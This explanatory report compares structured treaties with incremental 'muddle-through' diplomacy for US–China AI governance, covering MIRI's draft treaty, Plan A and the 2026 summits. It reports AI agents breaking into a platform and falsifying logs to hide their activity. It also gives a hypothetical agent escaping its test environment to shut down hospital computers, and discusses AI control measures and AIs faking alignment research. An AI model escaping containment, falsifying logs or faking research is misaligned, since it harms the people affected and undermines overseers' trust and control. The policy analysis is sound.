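# Structured and muddle-through international AI governance between great powers

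## What are the two approaches, and what do their supporters disagree about?

International AI governance is states' joint effort to manage artificial intelligence through treaties, declarations, shared standards and ordinary diplomacy. Its hardest problem is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Governments that want to limit the dangers of these systems can take two broad approaches. Under a structured approach, they cooperate through a detailed agreement with defined obligations, a standing body that applies the rules, and verification, which lets each party check that the others are keeping the agreement. Under a muddle-through approach, they cooperate on loosely stated aims and handle disputes and incidents themselves, case by case.

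National law alone will not do, because the risks cross borders. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, point out that only a handful of countries develop advanced AI systems and chips, yet no state can easily contain access to many of the models within its frontiers. Accidents travel too. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers and networks by themselves) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise at OpenAI, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country that slows its own companies down also has to worry that its rival will not. And some researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could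 cause human extinction, from which no country could exempt itself. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" of September 2026 is, in ordinary terms, a dialogue about AI.)

Great powers are the states whose participation decides whether an agreement works, and the United States and China matter most among them. One reason, which Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), is that the few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, in China, or in places that depend closely on one of the two. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht says he thinks most agreements without Washington would be a farce because American firms build most frontier models. He also expects a Chinese initiative without American backing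 to fail, since any country that joined it would risk losing access to American models and compute (the chips and computing operations that train and run AI). In September 2026, a group that began with 22 political leaders called for common standards and suggested a UN body to verify compliance, but neither Washington nor Beijing signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

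### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Structured" and "muddle-through" governance are the ends of a scale. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides three dimensions for measuring where an arrangement falls on it. Obligation means a rule legally binds a state, so that others may judge its conduct under international law. Precision means the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation means the parties let an outside body implement the rules, interpret them in particular cases, settle disputes and sometimes write new rules. All three are matters of degree, and any one can be high while the others are low.

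A fully structured AI agreement would be high on all three, and pure muddling through would be low on all three. Most real arrangements mix them. These are some of the ratings that Abbott and colleagues give, with every dimension simplified to high or low:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
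| European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The arms control treaties are the obvious precedent for a deal between rivals, but they were less structured than one might guess. They were binding and exact, but Washington and Moscow delegated hardly any authority to anyone else. An AI agreement with a standing body that rules on violations would require more delegation. With the European competition rules, by contrast, governments wrote vague articles and let the courts and the Commission develop them into a detailed body of law over time. Abbott and colleagues describe this as a common response to uncertainty.

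The three dimensions don't measure how much the rules demand. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. Two governments could sign a detailed agreement that caps AI training at a level no company plans to reach, or two presidents could informally agree to stop training altogether. Verification is also separate, since a rule can be binding and precise even if nobody can check compliance. In the AI debate, formal agreements, demanding rules and verification tend to go together, mostly because few people expect a rival to make a large sacrifice on the basis of an informal promise.

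### Lindblom's case for small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that muddling through, which usually means coping without a plan, can be a rational method. His example is an official in charge of policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, then set out every possible policy, from the abolition of markets to complete reliance on them, and use economic theory to find the one that achieves the most. Lindblom called this the root method. The official could instead aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals, and ignore the rest for now.

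That second way of working is the branch method, or muddling through. Lindblom admitted that it leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. He also gave the two methods different tests of success. A good policy under the root method is the best means to an agreed end, while under the branch method it is one that the people involved can agree on, even when they want it for different reasons.

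Lindblom gave four reasons why an official who proceeds in small steps "avoids serious lasting mistakes". The official knows from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. He does not need to make big jumps that depend on predictions no one knows enough to make. He can test the prediction behind each step when he takes the next one. And he can often repair an error more quickly than if the steps were large and far apart.

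Lindblom was writing about domestic policy, where an official works inside one government, but some of his argument also applies to great powers. Washington and Beijing can agree on a telephone line while they disagree about what AI is for, which is the kind of agreement the branch method aims for. The idea of repairing mistakes later is harder to apply. An official who has set the wrong interest rate can change it next month, but a government that has let a rival gain a decisive lead may be unable to recover, and nobody could repair a loss of control over superintelligence. Jonathan Bendor's review of the theory, *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing* (2015), found that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well, while the record of his positive case for small steps was more mixed.

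### One incident under each approach

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in software. Without anyone intending it, the agent gets out of its test environment and shuts down the computers of a hospital network in Chengdu. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a similar example of what the US and Chinese governments would probably want to discuss.

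Under the muddle-through approach, the Chinese government learns of the failure from the hospitals and cannot tell whether it is dealing with an accident, a crime or an attack. The US government may not hear of it unless the company chooses to report it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Even if an American official does call, each side investigates with its own people. China has the hospitals' machines and the United States has the company's logs, which may be unreliable because the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Senior officials, or the two leaders, then argue about what happened and who is to blame. They bargain over the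 outcome, which could be an apology, a payment, a quiet promise to restrain the company, new sanctions or nothing.

Under a structured agreement, the parties would have answered most of these questions before the incident. The agreement might list the disabling of a hospital as a reportable event and give the company twenty-four hours to tell its national regulator, which must then tell both Beijing and the standing body. Inspectors from that body examine the agent, the logs and the data centre where the agent ran. The body then decides whether anyone broke a specific provision, such as a ban on testing agents of this kind with an open internet connection. The agreement also sets the consequences, such as suspension of the agent, compensation for the hospitals, and perhaps a right for China to suspend one of its own obligations if Washington does nothing. Washington could still refuse to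 admit the inspectors, because virtually no international institution has a sovereign power to enforce its decisions, as Abbott and colleagues note. But that refusal would clearly breach the agreement.

This clarity requires letting foreign inspectors into an American AI company's data centre. Leicht writes that governments fear such access would give away model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), training processes, and even basic facts such as how much compute a model took, which a state may have strategic reasons to keep secret. This creates a dilemma, because the great powers' leaders are least willing to join the agreements that would constrain their countries most, and those they will readily join require little of them. Erica Lonergan observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the dialogue and incident channel of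 September 2026 would not restrain either country's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification.

This tendency is strong, but it need not last forever. Leicht recalls that the naval arms race after the First World War continued for four years despite all reasonable arguments against it. Britain and the United States signed the Washington Naval Treaty only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether governments can safely wait for similar conditions.

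### Three positions

Those who want a full agreement think the danger requires one and that good design can make up for a lack of trust. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances and verify the halt by tracking chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the treaty's main purpose as a stable and verifiable reduction in the risk of human extinction. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters under Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants a joint US–Chinese regime, but its Plan A would let AI progress continue at a controlled pace up to roughly the level of the best human minds and hold it there for about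 a decade. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, says the group finds Chinese consent plausible because Beijing shares many American worries and, being behind, would gain from a deal that kept the two countries level. Plan A is a scenario that assumes a wise and far-sighted United States, so it can show that such a deal is coherent but not that a president would sign it.

Klein and Patrick instead expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and functions and no institution in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, funds and clubs of large economies side by side. They think the form suits AI because governments need progress on several fronts at once, membership can change with the issue, and work can begin without painstaking treaty negotiations. They also see two drawbacks. Nobody coordinates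 the parts, so gaps and duplication appear, and rivals can choose whichever forum suits them or set up a competing one. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers left its governance badly fragmented. Klein and Patrick wrote in 2024 that the search for a single global institution had faded. The appeal for a UN body in September 2026 suggests that it has come back, at least among states that do not build most of the frontier models. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counted forty-nine proposals for new bodies and warned that many may underestimate how far states now prefer to extend existing institutions and sign nonbinding deals.

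A third group thinks that only modest steps are possible, mostly between Washington and Beijing. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told VOA that the limited results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" as a modest, pragmatic course. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, told readers to expect no treaty from the talks but still wanted the two sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Leicht makes the most detailed case for low expectations, though the deals he foresees could include other countries. He says that governments disagree about how much AI matters and will change their minds several times before any treaty is ready. His example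 is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and almost failed when AI became a political issue and heads of government reopened what their experts had settled. He therefore expects governance to be "narrow, transactional, and reactive". He does not find this reassuring, because leaders who negotiate in a crisis can produce an agreement like the Treaty of Versailles.

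Alexander objects to this readiness to "react to things as they come up". He thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could take the world from something like normal life to control by a superintelligence within a year or two, and that even a nimble government would struggle to respond. If he is right, Lindblom's fourth reason fails, because there would be no time to repair an error. Someone who expects slower progress has much less to fear from waiting, so this part of the disagreement is about forecasts. Alexander also holds that a government cannot react sensibly unless it knows what it is aiming for. This contradicts Lindblom, who held that people choose their aims and their next step together and may never agree on the aims. This second objection seems weaker than the first, because two rivals who disagree about what a good future with AI looks like might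 still agree that neither wants its hospitals shut down.

Alexander and Leicht both expect the opening for a serious agreement to come in a crisis, and both want a text ready by then. Alexander wants governments to use a complete plan with an end goal. Leicht wants short proposals "in the drawer" that tired leaders at a late-night summit could adopt individually.

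## What would a detailed agreement on AI require?

Two groups have written out what a complete agreement between the great powers might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, is written as a treaty, with numbered articles and a commentary on each. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a scenario in which its proposal, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

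Both proposals start from chips, which governments can count, but only Plan A would then let general-purpose AI go on improving.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model. A developer needs permission to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone may train freely below 10²². A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty, because many of them are already public and cannot be recalled.

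The ban starts below the amount of computation companies were already using to train models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. They would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they use computation as a proxy. They set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

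A company that needs permission for a training run must hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and estimate the FLOP the run will use. The code may use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, present in person at the data centre, must then both approve the run in writing.

The draft also controls chips, because its limits on training would not matter if people could train in secret. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored data centre. This threshold fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed on low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which adds up to 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A hobbyist could therefore run small experiments, but someone cheating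 with one undeclared cluster of this size would need two years to reach the forbidden range.

Governments get 120 days to find and register all larger clusters, and they update the register at least every 90 days. They announce each planned transfer of AI chips two weeks ahead. A broken chip counts as working until officials have overseen its destruction. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Private owners keep their property, though some with small clusters may have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

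Limits on computation don't stop developers from finding better algorithms, which achieve the same result with fewer operations. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training across many scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Officials sort this research into a controlled class, which governments must monitor, and a banned class, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or carry out. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, is unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models.

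Two bodies run the treaty. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy and can act only when its members agree. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, checking how people use them and policing the limits on research. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the draft is very high on obligation and precision but only moderately high on delegation, because the United States and China keep final authority.

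A country that suspects a hidden data centre can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, although doing so would show its rival where to look. The draft partly compensates for this veto power by letting each of the two run its own verification effort with its intelligence agencies and requiring the technical body to give both everything it learns.

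The treaty also has to cover countries other than the US and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a joint US–Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project. Countries that join may make, own and run AI chips under supervision. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

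A country might also join, build up a chip industry with foreign equipment, and then withdraw. To guard against this, the draft requires the Council's consensus for every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members. The Council can also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no country has a large surplus if it withdraws.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions later. Governments could also inventory chips in stages, for example by declaring data centres with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. But a slower inventory gives a state more time to hide chips.

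Scher and colleagues also concede many drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could use some of the new powers. A leader may well find the loss of secrets or of a lead intolerable, but Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider the race to superintelligence more dangerous.

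### Plan A

Plan A would put the world's chips under joint control in three steps, as Scott Alexander describes them in Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first order chip designers and factories to ship only to licensed customers, and send auditors to make sure they do. They then look for the chips that already exist. The biggest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments can trace most of the other chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Finally, owners move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect.

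Some of the monitoring technology does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent assessment by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics but still concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they tried seriously.

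The figure of 98.5 per cent deserves more doubt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, but its 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A manufacturer's records are little help once a smuggler has the chip. Inspectors inside China should produce better estimates than analysts abroad, and Beijing could help them, but the deal is supposed to work even if each government does all it can to cheat.

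The project assumes that a government cheats by hiding the remaining 1.5 per cent and using it to train dangerous military AI. It calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason Plan A has a schedule. Alexander also expects the agreement to collapse if it goes on for too long, and better chips and algorithms to make dangerous AI possible on small, easily hidden computers.

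Once each government can see what the other is doing, they set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train models and sell access to them worldwide, but only from monitored data centres. In the mid-2030s, when the ceiling reaches the level of the best human minds, the governments stop raising it and use AIs at that level to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

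Until someone solves that problem, Plan A relies on what researchers call control, which means keeping an AI harmless even if it has bad aims. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything these AIs do and report anything suspicious to people.

The agreement covers much more than data centres. Alexander imagines AI making the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one ((2.5/2)¹⁰), and the United States could easily crush China. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

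Around 2040, when researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. This removes the danger that a government will break the deal or start a war. It is also an enormous concession, because a government that hesitates to let foreign auditors into a data centre would have to give up sole control of its nuclear arsenal about a decade later.

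If the deal collapsed before then, each side might hold far more chips than at the start and could race faster than ever. Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to disable the chips if the agreement fails. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes it as giving any one of two to five actors the power to shut down AI computing worldwide. If it works, he prefers it to a switch that a government could use against its enemies while sparing itself.

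| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chips, research that advances general-purpose AI | AI capabilities, under a shared ceiling that rises; unmonitored chips; AI-driven growth outside special zones |
| Who inspects | The Coalition Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies | American and Chinese auditors, each checking the other country |
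| Who decides disputes | A dispute procedure in the treaty, with general policy set by the Executive Council by consensus | The United States and China jointly; other countries are little more than observers |
| What punishes cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project or disabling of chips | Loss of the deal, backed by the threat to disable compute |
| How long it must last | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | About a decade, until trusted AIs take over enforcement |

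### What the detail is for

Much of the detail in these plans is meant to settle arguments in advance. If a treaty merely banned "dangerous AI", each government would have to guess the purpose of its rival's experiments. MIRI's draft treats anyone who trains above its limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose. Scher and colleagues compare these limits with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Governments can try to measure a test's yield instead of arguing for years about whether the test was provocative.

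Detailed rules also give warning, because a country that wanted to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it would first have to break several smaller rules, such as by leaving chips off the register or sending inspectors away. Each breach gives the other side a reason to act early. Scher and colleagues admit that governments might still have too little time, because a country that kept its chips could quickly start using them for forbidden training. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft lets countries keep the chips because they are useful for running existing AI, which reduces the warning time but results in an agreement that people might tolerate.

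Promises also become easier to believe. Neither Washington nor Beijing has to trust the other's good intentions if its own inspectors can count the other's chips every week. Because the chips are in known places, each government also has reason to think that if it cheated, the other could disable its chips.

One weakness of exact rules is that a cheat knows where the limit is. A government could put fifteen H100s in each of a thousand buildings and claim that every site was too small to declare. MIRI's draft forbids splitting up a cluster for this purpose and restricts research on training across scattered sites. But inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

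### What carries over from nuclear inspection

People who propose an inspectorate for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. Scher and colleagues borrow its basic bargain, in which a country may keep a useful but dangerous technology if it lets inspectors see how the technology is used. The IAEA's methods are relevant too. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, and its inspectors can interview the facilities' operators. A treaty also need not contain every technical rule, since the IAEA worked out the details of inspection with each country separately.

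The comparison with the IAEA is limited because the agency mainly monitors countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to constrain the two strongest developers. American and Soviet arms control did constrain the two strongest powers, but its inspections were less intrusive. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory, but they could not enter the factory. An inspector outside a data centre can measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic, but these give only clues about what the chips are computing.

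An AI agreement would also have less room for failure than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet most people still regard it as worth having. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence in the wrong hands would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their agreement must not fail even once. Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that uranium stays the same from year to year, whereas a chip becomes more dangerous whenever someone finds a better algorithm to run on it.

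### Objections to the designs

Better algorithms could soon make MIRI's thresholds obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone could train a model with that capability without permission. To give the same protection, the limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

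To address this, MIRI's draft would lower the thresholds as needed and slow progress through the research ban. The monitored training runs would also show officials how fast algorithms were improving. But officials could not keep lowering the thresholds forever, because they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The treaty's long-term success therefore depends on the research ban, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with common hardware might pursue a new approach to AI without anyone noticing. This seems to be the weakest part of the draft, since the halt may have to last for decades.

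Plan A faces the same problem for a shorter time. It aims to hold back new algorithms and get most progress from additional chips, which inspectors can count. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers could still publish their ideas and that somebody would probably build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. One of the scenario's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to it if governments had the will and could limit the harm.

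Another participant pointed out that the secretive version, with Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories, would let both governments learn of any highly efficient algorithm, which either could then run in secret. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from terrorists and small companies but would not protect the deal between the two powers. Another suggestion in the same discussion was to let algorithms improve but restrict the supply of chips much more tightly. Its proponent thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

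MIRI's draft could also go out of date because of models that already exist by the time governments adopt it. It focuses on training and mostly lets people keep running old models, because in August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to do much AI research by themselves. Once a model can substantially automate that research, governments also have to monitor what people use it for, which is more intrusive and may be much harder. If a government saves the draft for a crisis, the draft may no longer cover the main danger by then.

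Others object to the controls themselves. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that Plan A's creators mean to prevent authoritarian rule, but he thinks their proposals are "profoundly authoritarian" and violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections of speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replies that limits on computing are far from the tyrannies of the twentieth century. Scher and colleagues answer the same complaint by arguing that without an agreement a private company would probably build superintelligence, and that between one and ten people might then control it. That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Naam doesn't expect it soon, and he is right that if his forecast holds, the controls would do a lot of harm and prevent very little.

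Nate Soares of MIRI expects superintelligence but doubts that Plan A would work as written, though he calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He thinks people who use AIs to help them work on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He also thinks the right conclusion may be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he expects people to ignore that conclusion and continue. He would prefer to shut down development altogether, but he can imagine Plan A producing the evidence that persuades world leaders to do so.

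The AI Futures Project takes a shutdown seriously but thinks it would be unstable and few governments would agree to it. Plan A's safeguards address part of Soares's worry, because an AI that cannot leave its data centre can do less harm if it has bad aims. They don't help much if the AI gives its supervisors a convincing but mistaken theory of alignment. Alexander recognises this, and says an early task would be to get the AIs to do honest alignment research rather than fake it. The project would also recommend going more slowly if the evidence called for it, but the agreement would then have to last longer while the hidden chips kept running and algorithms kept improving.

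## What have the United States and China agreed so far, and how would it work in an incident?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line between the two governments for serious AI incidents. American officials had also announced an understanding about human involvement in military action and a plan for "joint guardrails". So far, none of these measures restrains either country's AI development. They also rank low on obligation, precision and delegation, on the scale that Abbott and colleagues proposed.

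### Talks before the September summit

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by a foreign ministry official, and each side explained which risks worried it. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

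Biden and Xi Jinping made a firmer commitment at their last meeting, in Lima that November. Both leaders affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war on its own. It included no verification and covered only the decision itself. Either country could still use AI to spot what looks like an incoming missile or to advise its leader on how to respond, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might simply follow the advice.

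Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping during his visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called their discussion of AI constructive, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford University's DigiChina, was more doubtful about the promise of the new channels.

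The wording of the May summit was loose. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Beijing used much the same phrase. But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it, with Washington promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. She calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". The approach resembles Lindblom's muddling through, but the ambiguity becomes less useful when an official has to decide at short notice whether an event is serious enough to call the other side.

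### What the two governments wrote down in September

The current arrangement rests on texts produced by Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Trade negotiators did much of the preparation. On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI. At those meetings, Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

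The White House then published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both lists say that the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording on AI is nearly identical, so the negotiators presumably drafted it together.

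The American and Chinese accounts differ only slightly. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese promised it "in" November. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. AI is the seventh of the eight items on that list.

Neither government defined an incident or named the officials who would run the channel. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which events would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, that the leaders had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. They published shortly before the White House released its list, but their description still seems fair because the two governments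 have agreed to establish a channel without yet agreeing on how to use it.

The Chinese list ends with a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. So there may eventually be two lines of communication, one for AI and one for the armed forces, and both would be relevant if an AI agent entered a military network.

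The same summits achieved much more on trade. The governments created a Board of Trade, agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and launched a working group on agriculture. The board held its first meeting by video on November 13. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that easy results can build trust. The two governments can agree on specific numbers and set up working bodies when both want the result, which suggests that their vagueness on AI is not just a diplomatic habit.

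### What American officials added in November

Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the two countries wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he confirmed the plan to set up a direct line for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) presents the speech as mostly about trade and investment.

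An exchange of testing methods would go further than anything in the September texts. A laboratory that learns how a rival tests for dangerous behaviour might catch a problem it would otherwise miss. Neither side would have to stop anything, though some tests might reveal what a model can do. But Bessent said only that he expected such an exchange, and the Chinese list from September does not include one.

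Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The Straits Times described the incident channel in weaker terms than the September texts, reporting that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other and that it was still unclear what this would cover and how it would work.

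The most specific announcement came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second rule would be much easier to keep, because it would only require a person to take part in launching a major operation such as an invasion, while the first would apply whenever software picks a target for a drone.

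Either version is also looser than the Lima statement, because Bessent spoke of human *involvement*, while the leaders in Lima spoke of human *control*. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a list of a hundred targets is involved but doesn't control much. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He adds that China's armed forces want AI partly so that they can decide faster than an enemy, and having a person check each decision slows this down.

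VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi may well have agreed to something like it, since it fits Beijing's general language about human control. But if the two governments later disagree about a particular weapon, they will have no shared text to consult.

Trump made his own announcement on November 20, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, and in Shenzhen, the same week as his announcement, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Joint guardrails are compatible with that opposition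 if he means a private understanding with Xi, and he may.

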